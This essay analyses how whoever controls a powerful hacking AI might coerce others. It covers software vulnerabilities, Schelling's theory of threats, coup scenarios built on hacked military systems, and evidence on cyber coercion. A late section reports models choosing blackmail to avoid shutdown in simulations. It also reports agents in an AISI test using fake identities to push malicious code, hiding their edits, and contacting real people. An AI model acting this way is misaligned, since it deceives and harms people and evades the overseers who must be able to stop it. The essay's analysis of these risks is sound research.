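# Coercion by whoever controls powerful hacking AI

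## Software vulnerabilities and what makes a threat work

An actor that controls an AI system far better than others at finding and exploiting software flaws could try to turn that advantage into bargaining power. It might want money, a contract, a change in the law or to be left alone, and it could back its demand by threatening computer systems that the other side depends on. *Security leverage* is bargaining power that comes from being able to harm or expose another party's computers, or leave them undefended. The subject draws on older work about how software fails and gets repaired, and about why threats between states succeed or fail. It became a practical matter in 2026, when AI systems began to find previously unknown flaws in large numbers.

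### From a flaw to a stopped hospital

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. It is a *zero-day* if the software's maker does not know about it, so no fix exists yet. To gain access or cause harm, an attacker needs an *exploit*, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. Building one has usually taken skilled people a lot of time, which is one reason most vulnerabilities are not exploited. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts the share of discovered vulnerabilities that anyone has exploited at 5 to 6 percent.

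In September 2020, ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can sell the key, disabled Düsseldorf University Hospital. The attackers got in through a vulnerability in remote-access software made by Citrix. An update had been available since January, and the head of Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, said his agency had warned of the flaw then (Fortune, 2020). Critics accused the hospital of neglect, but the hospital said it had installed the update as soon as Citrix released it. CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, a case record from a NATO-accredited research centre, gives a likely explanation of how both accounts could be true: the attackers could have planted their program before the update, and it then lay dormant for months.

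Hidden access like this, gained and kept for later use, is called a *foothold*. The Düsseldorf case was probably not an isolated one. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2020) reproduced a notice in which the BSI said it was learning of more and more Citrix systems that intruders had entered before the January update and could still reach after it. A patch closes the way in but does not remove an intruder who has already used it. Footholds can also begin with human error. At Ireland's health service in 2021, according to The Irish Times, an employee opened a malicious attachment on 18 March, the criminals arranged lasting access a week later, and they set off the encryption on 14 May.

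The Düsseldorf attack damaged 30 servers, including systems that coordinated staff, beds and treatment. The hospital cancelled hundreds of operations and stopped admitting new patients. An ambulance took a woman with an aortic aneurysm to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away, where she died shortly after arrival. An investigation later concluded that she would probably have died anyway. The ransom note named no sum and was addressed to the affiliated university. When the police told the attackers that they had hit a hospital, the attackers handed over the decryption key without payment. Decryption still took nearly two weeks, during which the hospital worked at no more than half its usual capacity.

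Most vulnerabilities never get this far because somebody finds and repairs them. *Disclosure* means telling the maker, and later the public, about a vulnerability. In coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement, the finder reports privately to the maker, who investigates and prepares a fix before the details are published. Microsoft called this "a widely adopted industry practice" in a statement to Help Net Security's *BlueHammer* (2026). The *patch gap* is the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and the installation of a fix on the systems that have it. Just Security notes that the last part, from the release of a patch to its installation, commonly takes weeks or months. The National Audit Office found that England's health service received critical alerts in March and April 2017 to patch its systems, before the WannaCry ransomware struck on 12 May.

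### Who could make a threat, and of what kind

*Offensive cyber capability* is the ability to find vulnerabilities, build exploits and carry an intrusion through to its goal. It becomes *concentrated capability* when one actor, or very few, hold it at a level that others cannot match or defend against. Whether any AI system yet gives its owner that much of a lead is disputed. The most obvious potential holder is the AI company that trains the model. A state could also hold the capability, through its own system or through authority over a company. So could a faction inside either, such as a group of employees or officials with privileged access, or an AI system acting on its own. A thief could hold it too. After the AI company Anthropic restricted its model Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, at least one group got unauthorised access through a vendor, according to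 Just Security.

Any of these holders could threaten to publish flaws, exploit them, or withhold the means of defending against them. The differences matter because they determine who would do the harm.

Once a working exploit is public, anyone can use it until the maker produces a fix and owners install it. Microsoft has faced a small-scale version of this pressure since April 2026, when a researcher with a grievance against the company, calling himself Nightmare Eclipse, began releasing exploits for unpatched Windows flaws. TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* counted ten by August, and the researcher had timed the latest for the hours just after Microsoft's monthly update. In September he turned out to be a former Microsoft employee (Kovacs, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*). The releases continued, and Arghire (2026), in *Nightmare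 Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*, described another in November.

Microsoft called such releases "never justifiable" and hinted at legal action, then withdrew the hint after a backlash among researchers. The researcher said that Microsoft had broken an agreement with him. He also claimed, as Lawfare discusses, that it had deleted the account he used to report bugs. The Record noted that nobody had verified the details of his complaints, though other security professionals have made similar ones. The campaign is unusual as coercion because, in the statements TechRadar quotes, he complains of a past wrong and doesn't say what would make him stop. That is closer to punishment than to bargaining. Still, he kept Microsoft busy for more than half a year with a modest stock of flaws.

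A holder that exploits the flaws itself can choose the victim, the timing and the extent of the harm, and can sometimes undo it, as the Düsseldorf attackers did with their decryption key. But it is then responsible for the attack, and a victim that can identify the holder knows whom to prosecute or strike back at.

Whoever controls a powerful hacking AI can coerce others without attacking them, by withholding its help with defence or setting conditions for it. An AI system that finds flaws for an intruder can find the same flaws for the software's owner, who can then repair them, so whoever controls the system decides who gets to repair early. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, mostly large American technology firms, so that they could secure widely used software before comparable models reached criminals. It attached no demands, but Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets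 the World on Edge* objected that a private company was deciding alone which critical infrastructure would be defended first. European governments, largely left out of the programme, raised much the same complaint.

### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

The standard vocabulary for threats of this kind comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its opening chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", distinguishes brute force, which takes something directly, from coercion, which makes someone hand it over. A thief who empties a bank's accounts is using brute force, while one who threatens to scramble the bank's records unless it pays is using coercion. Schelling wrote that brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration. The distinction matters for whoever controls hacking AI because they could perhaps steal money or designs outright, but not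 a regulatory exemption or a treaty, which somebody on the other side has to sign.

Coercion comes in two forms. *Deterrence* is a threat meant to stop someone from acting, such as "do not nationalise us, or we publish." *Compellence*, Schelling's term, is a threat meant to make someone act, such as "grant us this contract by Friday, or we publish." Compellence is harder, for reasons Schelling gives in *The Art of Commitment*. A deterrer can prepare its response and wait, leaving the target to make the first move. A compeller has to move first and set a deadline, since otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. The deadline must be long enough for the target to comply but short enough that it has to. The demand is also vaguer, because an instruction like "cooperate" leaves open how much and for how long, whereas "do nothing" is clear enough.

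Compellence often means harming the target until it gives in, so the harm must be of a kind that can stop. Ransomware fits this pattern well because the damage is already under way and the decryption key ends it. Publishing an exploit is poorly suited to compellence because it can't be undone. A holder who carries out that threat has nothing left to threaten with, unless they have kept other flaws in reserve to release one at a time.

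Withholding defence looks more like the blockades Schelling discussed, which do their harm slowly and never present the victim with a single shocking act to answer. In his example, from June 1945, French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew, and that was enough to make it withdraw. But the French depended completely on those supplies, and a target with other sources of protection would feel the loss much less.

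Every threat also needs an *assurance*, a believable promise that the harm will not follow if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. In deterrence, each day the target complies and is not harmed confirms the promise. In compellence, the target must trust the coercer about the future, and Schelling notes that ordinary blackmailers have trouble with this. A hacker has the same trouble because he can give up an exploit and still hold a copy, and the victim may never be sure that a foothold is gone. Keeping the foothold would let the hacker enforce a concession that takes years to deliver, such as a regulator's continued compliance, but it would also give the regulator good reason to expect more demands.

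### When a target should give in

The political scientists Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), reduce the target's decision to two questions. How likely is the challenger to carry out the threat if I resist? And how likely is it to leave me alone if I comply? A little algebra turns these into a condition. Let H be the harm, q_r the probability of suffering it after refusal, and q_c the probability of suffering it after compliance. Refusing costs the target q_r × H on average. Complying costs the concession, C, plus whatever risk remains, q_c × H. The target does better by complying only if

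C < (q_r − q_c) × H.

In a hypothetical case, a company faces a harm of $1 billion, with a probability of 0.3 if it refuses a demand (q_r) and 0.1 if it complies (q_c). Refusal has an expected cost of $300 million. Compliance costs the concession plus an expected $100 million, so the company should concede at most $200 million. If the company comes to think that complying won't make the harm less likely, q_c rises to 0.3 and the most it should concede falls to zero, even though the harm is as large as before and the threat just as believable.

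The probabilities are the target's beliefs, so a bluff can succeed and a sincere threat can fail. The harm counts only as far as the target cares about it, which matters when a flaw in a company's product would mainly hurt its customers. C has to include the indirect harms of giving in, such as encouraging further demands. The formula treats the target as indifferent to risk, but a government facing the loss of its power grid might well concede more than the formula suggests.

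The q_c term covers harm from any source, including people the holder does not control. Even after the target complies, another party may still find the same flaw independently (*rediscovery*) and use it. When the threat is to withhold defence, nearly all the harm comes from outsiders. In that case q_r is the chance that somebody attacks an unprotected system, and the holder's offer is valuable only to the extent that its tools reduce that chance.

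Making a threat more frightening can also backfire. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the holder in the example stages a demonstration that raises q_r from 0.3 to 0.5, but seems so aggressive that q_c also rises, from 0.1 to 0.4. The most the company should concede then falls from $200 million to $100 million. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma and offers it as a reason strong states succeed in only about a third of their attempts at coercion.

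Cebul and colleagues tested part of the idea in a 2018 survey experiment with 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers randomly varied which side had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam or made further demands. When China was stronger, respondents found its threat more believable and its promise of restraint less believable. A record of keeping bargains made the promise more believable. The respondents were members of the public imagining a territorial dispute, not ministers facing a hacker, but the mechanism does not depend on territory. Like a strong state, a holder whose AI could break into almost anything would have severe trouble making a promise of restraint believable, with no record of restraint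 to point to.

People disagree about how much such a holder could gain through coercion. Some think a single holder with a large enough lead could threaten so much harm, and make resistance so hopeless, that it could win major concessions. Sceptics argue from the history of cyber conflict that hacking threats rarely win anything, because targets doubt the threat, the promise to hold back if they comply, or both. Others expect the lead to disappear as rivals catch up and owners patch their systems. Still others think the holder's leverage would come from controlling who may use defensive AI, which requires no attack. These four views differ on how far ahead the leading systems are and for how long, whether a holder can prove its power without using it up, how fast threatened parties can repair their systems, and which rules or counter-threats would restrain the holder.

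## The case that one holder of hacking AI could extract concessions

The most developed argument that a large lead in hacking would give its holder power over others comes from research on coups. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They hardly discuss bargaining, but a group that could plausibly seize power has something to bargain with, and coups have always relied partly on threats. They count over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 in which elites used force or the threat of it.

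### Exclusive access and the hacked army

Rulers today depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Forethought regards this as one of the main checks on anyone who wants to take over a country. Advanced AI could weaken that check by doing their work. Forethought assumes AI systems that surpass top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, including offensive cyber capability. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, each doing a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. Different groups could still keep each other in check if everyone had access to these systems, but Forethought sees a danger if only a few people do.

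This could come about gradually. The number of companies at the frontier may shrink as training costs rise, or a government may merge the leading projects for security. The first company to automate AI research might also pull away from the others. Access could then narrow within the leading project. Forethought expects companies to withhold their most dangerous capabilities from the public, and perhaps from most of their own employees, for good safety reasons. But a chief executive or a head of state could demand an exemption, and once AI systems do the research, there may be few human researchers left to object. Restricting a dangerous model out of caution can therefore contribute to the concentration that Forethought fears. A year after the report came out, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which matches the first part of this pattern, the withholding of dangerous capabilities.

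The pathway that depends most on hacking is a coup using hacked military robots and drones. Forethought concedes that nobody could do this today. Armed forces are vulnerable to cyberattack, but they do not yet rely on weapons that operate without soldiers. If they come to rely on them, an attacker who broke into enough robots and drones at once could disable some and command the rest. The attacker would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

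Forethought gives two reasons why one group might be able to break into so many systems at once. A group far ahead of everyone else could find flaws in many different systems at the same time, and the systems may also be similar. If one company's AI designs most of a country's military equipment in a hurry, it may reuse the same software throughout, so a few vulnerabilities would give access to most of it. In Forethought's example, a president and a few senior officials reserve the most advanced hacking AI for themselves. When the legislature opposes him, the president breaks into the army's machines, uses the ones he controls to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature.

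In Schelling's terms this is brute force, since the president takes what he wants without anyone's agreement. He could also use the threat of it to coerce. A legislature that believed he could abolish it might pass his bills to prevent that. But legislators might see nothing to gain by giving in, because a president who can abolish the legislature whenever he likes has trouble credibly promising to leave it alone.

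Forethought also describes uses of hacking that need no robot soldiers. A head of state could attack his own country's infrastructure, blame a foreign power and claim emergency powers. Plotters could break into military communications and make it look as though their coup had already succeeded. The second is the closest to coercion, because it works by persuading officers that resistance is pointless. It also requires less capable technology, since the plotters only have to fool the people who might stop them.

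The report bases its case on assumptions and historical analogy, and is open about how much it assumes. It says the risk depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and that experts disagree about whether and when such AI will arrive. It also says the risk does not require a single dominant company but is much higher if there is one.

### Reactions to Mythos Preview in April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, several commentators asked what the company could have done with it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the most detailed answer in *Claude Mythos #2* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had been able to hack into "basically anything" when nobody knew that this was possible or would have been looking for it. He thought the company could have used the capability itself or released it to everyone. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations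 the model for defensive work. Mowshowitz feared that some governments and rival firms would have chosen differently. He quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who asked whether China's government would have let a Chinese company do what Anthropic did, and whether the American government would have allowed it if it had similar control over its AI companies.

The power Mowshowitz describes depends a good deal on surprise. An intruder can use a flaw as long as nobody suspects it, but demanding a concession means revealing that a danger exists. His account is therefore better evidence that Anthropic could have stolen secrets or money than that it could have won a policy change.

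The most repeated remark came from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said that a private company now had "incredibly powerful zero-day exploits of almost every software project you've heard of." Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted it to show how the new model centralised power. The fuller version that Mowshowitz reproduces mainly criticised the government. In it, Piper went on to say that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had ordered the government not to work with the company at all. Her description also goes somewhat beyond Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had developed many of them into exploits.

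The order arose from a contract dispute. According to Platformer, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by trying to declare the company a supply chain risk, but a judge blocked the move. In that dispute, the state put pressure on the company that held the capability. The dispute predates the announcement of Mythos, so we can't infer from it whether the model gave Anthropic any leverage. But it does show that a government can hurt an AI company in ways that have nothing to do with computers. Mowshowitz worried that officials might go further and take over the leading AI companies because they could not tolerate anyone else having such power. The AI's holder would then be a state, which also has an army and courts.

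None of these commentators alleged that Anthropic had threatened anyone. The Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called Anthropic's handling of the model "public-spirited". The critics worried that so much had depended on one company's choice, and that the next holder might choose differently.

### A coup route that needs no robot army

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a May 2026 forum post by callumzc, revisits Forethought's argument and describes a route to power that is less dramatic than hacked drones and could happen sooner. A small group gets privileged or early access to hacking AI and uses it to find weaknesses in politically important infrastructure. It times an attack for an election, a succession or a constitutional crisis. The disruption damages public trust and stops institutions from coordinating, while the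 group uses its existing connections in politics, the bureaucracy or the security services to claim authority. Defenders struggle because few of them have comparable tools or can see the whole attack.

Callumzc argues that Mythos makes the early part of this plan, through the well-timed attack, more plausible by shrinking the *minimum viable coalition*, the smallest group that could carry out the disruption. The rest of the plan is ordinary politics. It requires allies in the security services, and a hacking model does not provide them.

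The plan contains no demand, but a group that had prepared such an attack could easily add one by offering to call the attack off in exchange for posts in government or a delayed vote. The timing would help the group, because a government in the middle of a disputed election cannot wait months for software makers to repair the flaws. But the government would also have reason to doubt the offer, since the group could make the same threat at the next crisis.

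The post casts doubt on the idea of a single dominant holder. Callumzc sees no credible reason to think that other leading AI companies will stay far behind, and expects similar capabilities to reach freely available models eventually. If so, more small groups could cause disruption, but none would have a monopoly on these capabilities. Callumzc also expects plotters to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever company decides who gets early protection, as Anthropic does through Glasswing, so a single holder could be coerced as easily as it could coerce others.

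One of several objections in the comments was that much infrastructure is already so poorly defended that motivated people in their twenties can break into important systems with ordinary tools, and that the exploit is rarely the decisive part of an attack. If so, a better supply of exploits changes less than the post suggests. The objection seems right about any single intrusion, but it applies less to a plan that requires many intrusions at a chosen moment, where an AI that can work without tiring would help most.

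Another commenter argued that secrecy itself creates the danger, because the longer Anthropic keeps Mythos to itself, the more valuable its private exploits become and the more tempting they are to seize. The commenter compared the model to a radio station during the Libyan coup of 1969, a unique asset that every faction wants to control, and said that such an asset ends up serving those who hold power or those who want it, unless its owners seek power themselves or it stops being unique. The commenter therefore favoured wider release, while Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders time. Both sides assume that exclusive possession is very valuable, but they disagree about whether a head start for selected defenders is worth the risk.

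Commenters also suggested that the first victims might be weak states. One commenter agreed and proposed looking for countries with little state capacity, dependence on a few critical computer systems, and poor civilian control of the military. Another added that these governments would have no relationship with the leading AI companies. This is probably the most realistic version of the argument, because a small country with one electronic payment system has more to lose from a single intrusion than the United States does, and fewer people who could repair the damage.

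*the coup that arrived early*, another forum post, went further than callumzc and said that Mythos and Glasswing had made Forethought's threat models look like "a description of the present." That is too strong, because the autonomous armies in Forethought's main hacking pathway do not yet exist, although Anthropic did keep a powerful hacking model from the public, as Forethought had expected an AI company to do.

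### What would make the holder strong

These arguments rely on several conditions, each of which relates to a term in the rule that a target should make a concession C only if C < (q_r − q_c) × H. Here H is the harm, q_r is the chance of suffering it after refusing, and q_c is the chance after complying.

**A lead over rivals.** The holder can only sell protection from a danger that it controls. Let h_r be the chance that the holder attacks after a refusal, h_c the chance that it attacks after compliance, and p the chance that somebody else causes the same harm anyway. If the two dangers are independent and the harm can happen only once, then

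q_r − q_c = (h_r − h_c) × (1 − p).

With h_r at 0.3 and h_c at 0.1, the company in the earlier example, facing a $1 billion harm, should concede at most $200 million if no rival could do the same damage (p at zero). If rivals have an even chance of doing it (p at 0.5), the limit falls to $100 million. A lead therefore helps the holder mainly by keeping down q_c, the risk that remains after the target has paid. How long p would stay low is disputed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that freely available models would take about six months to match the leading ones at finding bugs. Ball thought hacking capabilities like those of Mythos would be generally available in one to two years.

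**Shared software.** Most of the world's computers run one of a few operating systems and browsers, so a single flaw can expose millions of machines, which raises H. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guessed that if Mythos had become free for anyone to download in February 2026, it would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with a substantial chance of about $1 trillion. He did not expect the damage to be huge within days, and he described his views as those of a non-expert with low confidence. No single company would bear all of that loss, but a government might care about most of it, so governments are the natural target for a threat to publish.

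The holder is also exposed to flaws in software it shares with its targets. If an American agency keeps a flaw in a common operating system secret, American companies remain vulnerable to it too. A threat to publish the flaw is less believable because publishing it would also endanger those companies. Ball pointed out that this restraint disappears when a foreign government builds its own software, as France did with its substitute for the video-calling service Zoom. A flaw in such software would affect fewer people, so H is smaller, but an outsider could exploit it without endangering itself, so q_r is higher.

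**Slow repair.** A threat to use a flaw works only until somebody fixes the flaw. According to Mowshowitz, less than 1 percent of the flaws Mythos had found had been both reported to the software's makers and patched in April, partly because Anthropic was limiting its reports to avoid overwhelming the people who maintain the software. Even when a fix exists, many hospitals and local governments don't install updates regularly. Slow repair keeps q_r high for long enough for the coercer to set a deadline and wait for an answer. But it can also raise q_c, because a target that has conceded something to get the details of a flaw is still exposed to anyone who rediscovers it before the repair is done.

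**Cheap attacks in parallel.** Anthropic said that the series of runs that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. A threat is easier to believe when it costs little to carry out, so lower costs raise q_r. Running many attacks at once can also raise H by more than the number of victims suggests. When Düsseldorf's hospital lost its systems, the ambulance could drive to Wuppertal, but it would have had nowhere to go if every hospital in the region had lost its systems that night. However, the $20,000 figure covers only the search for flaws, and retaliation could cost an attacking company or state far more.

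**Few people are needed.** A hacking campaign has traditionally needed a team, and any member might refuse, warn the victim or talk to the press. If an AI does most of the hacking, fewer people can do so and q_r goes up. But team members can also hold a leader to a promise. A target dealing with a large organisation can hope that its lawyers, board and employees would object to a second round of extortion. A target dealing with one person and a model has only that person's word, so q_c goes up too. Some commenters on callumzc's post worried that an employee might find a valuable exploit and quietly sell it to a broker. The holder's promise would then be worthless even if its leaders meant to keep it.

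**Weak outside oversight.** If nobody can inspect or punish the holder, it has less to fear from carrying out its threat, which raises q_r. Wong (2026), in *Claude Mythos Is Everyone's Problem*, wrote that in theory only AI companies' own morals and their investors govern them. This overstates how free a company would be to extort someone, because extortion and computer intrusion are already crimes. Browne (2026), in *Right problem, wrong solution*, noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly asked for regulation, while his peers and the Trump administration had opposed it. The real gap is in finding out what a company's models can do. Forethought pointed out in 2025 that no rule required companies to publicly disclose the capabilities of models they used internally. Inspectors would make attacks harder to prepare, but they could also confirm that a company had reported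 the flaws it promised to report. Without inspectors, the target has to guess whether the company is preparing an attack and whether it has kept its promise.

Most of these conditions both strengthen the threat and weaken the assurance. They help the holder most clearly when the target is desperate to avoid an immediate harm and cares little about the next demand, such as a minister who needs the power grid to work through one cold week. They are least useful for winning a lasting concession, such as a permanent exemption from regulation, because the target then has years to regret its decision and repair its systems.

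### An AI system as the holder

The holder might also be an AI system using its hacking ability for its own ends, rather than a person or an organisation. This idea is older than any system that could do it. In scenarios published in 2023, a much more capable successor to the language model GPT-4 breaks into power grids and communication networks so that people cannot shut it down, but it makes no demands. The only explicit threat in those scenarios comes from human terrorists, who use an AI to design a virus and threaten to release it.

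An AI system could still have an obvious use for threats if it were pursuing a goal that shutdown would prevent it from reaching. *managing misalignment* describes simulations in which researchers gave models the role of an email agent that learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models chose blackmail in as many as 96 percent of runs, and telling them not to blackmail only modestly reduced the rate. This was coercion in the full sense, because it combined a demand with a threat of harm if the demand was refused. But the experimenters had planted the embarrassing secret that gave the model leverage. The model did not have to find a vulnerability, prove that it had one or threaten a real person.

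A July 2026 test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to real-world conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the simulation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most in one sustained effort by a single agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

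In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. The agent researched the project's maintainers, proposed a change containing the code, and then used several fake identities it had created to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent real people messages and files intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

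The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that stopping them had depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's account describes manipulation, with no sign of coercion. It mentions no threat to harm the maintainer or the project if the maintainer refused, so nothing made q_r higher than q_c in the compliance condition. The fake identities created the impression that other people wanted the change, which is a way of getting someone to agree by deceiving them. A coercer needs the victim to understand the situation at least well enough to see what will happen if they refuse.

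The incident is still relevant to coercion because the agent could not simply take the maintainer's approval, so it tried to get it by deceiving the maintainer, which nobody had told it to do. A more capable agent facing the same obstacle might try a threat if deception failed, but whether it would is unknown. The incident involved a small number of runs under unusual conditions, and a mistake in some of the instructions had led agents to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI notes that this cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI's technical paper, excerpted in Willison (2026), leaves open whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people.

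An agent like this would also struggle to make a bargain. The victim of a threat from an account created that week would have no record by which to judge its promises, and an agent that can change its identity when challenged can also do so after being paid. The agent could also be shut down, because it ran on computers that somebody else controlled. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and terminated every run within an hour of the alert. An AI system that had copied itself elsewhere would be harder to stop, but none of the agents in the test tried to break out of AISI's isolated environment.

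## The case that hacking threats rarely win concessions

Most scholars of cyber conflict think hacking is a poor way to win concessions, though they accept that it can do a lot of damage and that states constantly use it to spy on and harass each other. Policymakers are more hopeful. *Minding the Gap?* (2025), by the political scientist Erica Lonergan, compares academic research with American policy debates from the mid-2010s to 2024. According to Columbia SIPA's *Professor Erica Lonergan Awarded the 2025 Amos Perlmutter Prize* (2026), many American practitioners remain optimistic about using cyber capabilities to coerce others and tend to overestimate what adversaries could achieve in the same way. Officials know about secret operations that scholars cannot study, so some of their optimism may rest on better evidence.

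### Four requirements

Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, asked whether states could meet four requirements from the general theory of coercion by hacking. Erica Lonergan, who published that paper as Borghard, later restated the requirements in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023). A coercer must communicate its demand clearly, make its threat credible, threaten harm that outweighs what the target gains by defying it, and reassure the target that compliance will end the matter.

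In a RAND Corporation study of cyber operations by Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that states often made no distinct threat and no unambiguous demand. Vagueness probably protects the attacker, since a state that never admits to an attack is harder to punish for it, but the victim then doesn't know what would make the attacks stop. An AI company could avoid this problem by stating its threat and demand in a letter, but everyone would then know who was behind the threat.

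A credible threat requires both the means and the will to carry it out. Hackers have trouble proving that they have the means, because a target that learns how an attack would work can block it. The means are also hard to keep ready. A missile can sit in its silo for years, but a routine software update may close the way into a network at any time. Borghard and Lonergan similarly argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) that a state that wants to retaliate after an attack may have no suitable operation when it needs one, and can't be certain of the effects if it does. Lonergan and Poznansky observe that leaders often choose hacking because they want to act without sending troops or facing serious political consequences. A target that notices this can conclude that the coercer lacks the will to go further.

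Hacking also often does too little damage to force concessions. Most cyber operations do fairly minor damage that the victim can reverse, and a government will put up with a lot of broken computers before it gives up territory or a weapons programme.

Lonergan and Poznansky call assurance perhaps the most difficult requirement. The target has to trust the coercer, and in a long-term bargain, such as an exemption from regulation, the coercer also has to trust the target to keep its word. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that an attacker will struggle to keep a target complying because it cannot show what it will be able to do in the future.

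Other tools of coercion also fail often. Lonergan and Poznansky's examples include President Obama's warning to Syria about chemical weapons, years of sanctions against North Korea, and Germany's bombing of London. They argue that enthusiasts expect too much of hacking when they expect it to outperform these tools, and that sceptics overlook how often other tools fail. They also warn that a state with few alternatives may try to coerce by hacking even if it expects to fail, and could do serious damage.

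### Harm that the victim can repair

Gartzke argues that being able to hurt people doesn't make it useful to hurt them. A driver in a stopped car could kill the pedestrians crossing in front of it by pressing the accelerator, but drivers have nothing to gain by this, so people walk in front of stopped cars all the time. He thinks writers on cyberwar list what hackers could damage without explaining what political result the damage would bring.

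Shutting down a power grid or closing an airport could be enormously expensive for the victim, but Gartzke expects engineers to repair most of the damage quickly and at modest cost. Giving in wouldn't recover the victim's losses, so those losses are no reason to give in. The damage matters politically only if it changes the balance of power or reveals something about what the attacker could do next. The attack also antagonises the victim and shows it where its defences were weak.

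Gartzke illustrates this with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. If Japan's bombs could only have disabled American ships for hours, days or possibly weeks, the attack would still have started a total war. Japan would have gained little from the surprise unless it had then invaded the American mainland. Gartzke thinks the damage from hacking is similarly temporary, so hacking is mainly useful to attackers who can exploit the disruption with conventional force. He therefore expects cyberwar to appeal most to strong states facing weaker opponents.

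If he is right, a state with an army would get far more leverage than a company from the same hacking AI. Either could disable a neighbouring country's radar, but only the state could then send in aircraft.

Gartzke's argument is weaker when the coercer can keep the harm going. A victim has no reason to concede over a blackout that has ended, but it does have a reason if the hacker can get back in after every repair and cause another. Some harm also can't be repaired, such as the publication of secrets. Even repairable damage can be disastrous for a victim short of time. Düsseldorf's hospital had the decryption key and still needed nearly two weeks to restore its data. Gartzke was asking what changes the balance of power between countries, but a hospital or a small company may not survive long enough for that balance to matter.

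### Counting the concessions

In their book *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness tried to measure how often hacking works, using a dataset they built of documented cyber operations between rival states. Each entry is a major operation with some impact on foreign policy, and can cover thousands or even millions of separate incidents. They sorted the operations into espionage, disruption (such as flooding a website with traffic until it fails) and degradation (damaging or destroying part of the target's network). They counted an operation as a success only if it compelled the target and led to an observable concession.

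The book found that 11 of 192 episodes (5.7 percent) succeeded, according to a critical review also titled *Cyber Strategy* (Newsome, 2018). A later version of the dataset, described in Valeriano and Jensen's 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, contains 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. Of these, 11 (4 percent) appear to have produced even a temporary political concession. Most of the 11 were part of long American counterespionage campaigns, usually against China or Russia. All 11 also involved other pressure or bargaining, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats, so the figures cannot show how much the hacking contributed.

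Some of the coding is disputable. In 2014 hackers leaked confidential information from Sony Pictures, damaged its network and demanded that it not release a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. Distributors gave in, and then Sony did too, although it eventually released the film as a download. The researchers coded the attack as a failure because North Korea did not get the outcome it intended. Counting it as a success would raise the success rate in the book only from 5.7 to about 6.3 percent.

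The choice of denominator matters much more. Newsome objects that most of the attackers never wanted a concession. They were stealing secrets or spreading misinformation, and often preferred that the victim not notice. Of the 272 operations, 148 were espionage and 89 were disruption. That leaves 35 cases of degradation, the only type that Valeriano and his colleagues thought tended to produce concessions. If all 11 successes came from those 35 operations, the success rate would be 31 percent, close to the one third that Pauly gives for coercion by strong states in general. This estimate is generous, because some of the successes may belong to the other types. But a success rate that counts 148 espionage operations is a poor measure of how often hackers get what they demand.

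The dataset also misses some cases. Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge that countless operations remain secret. If a victim gives in to a threat immediately, there may be no attack to record. The data cover only rival states, which have strong reasons to refuse each other's demands, and leave out ransomware gangs, which depend on victims paying.

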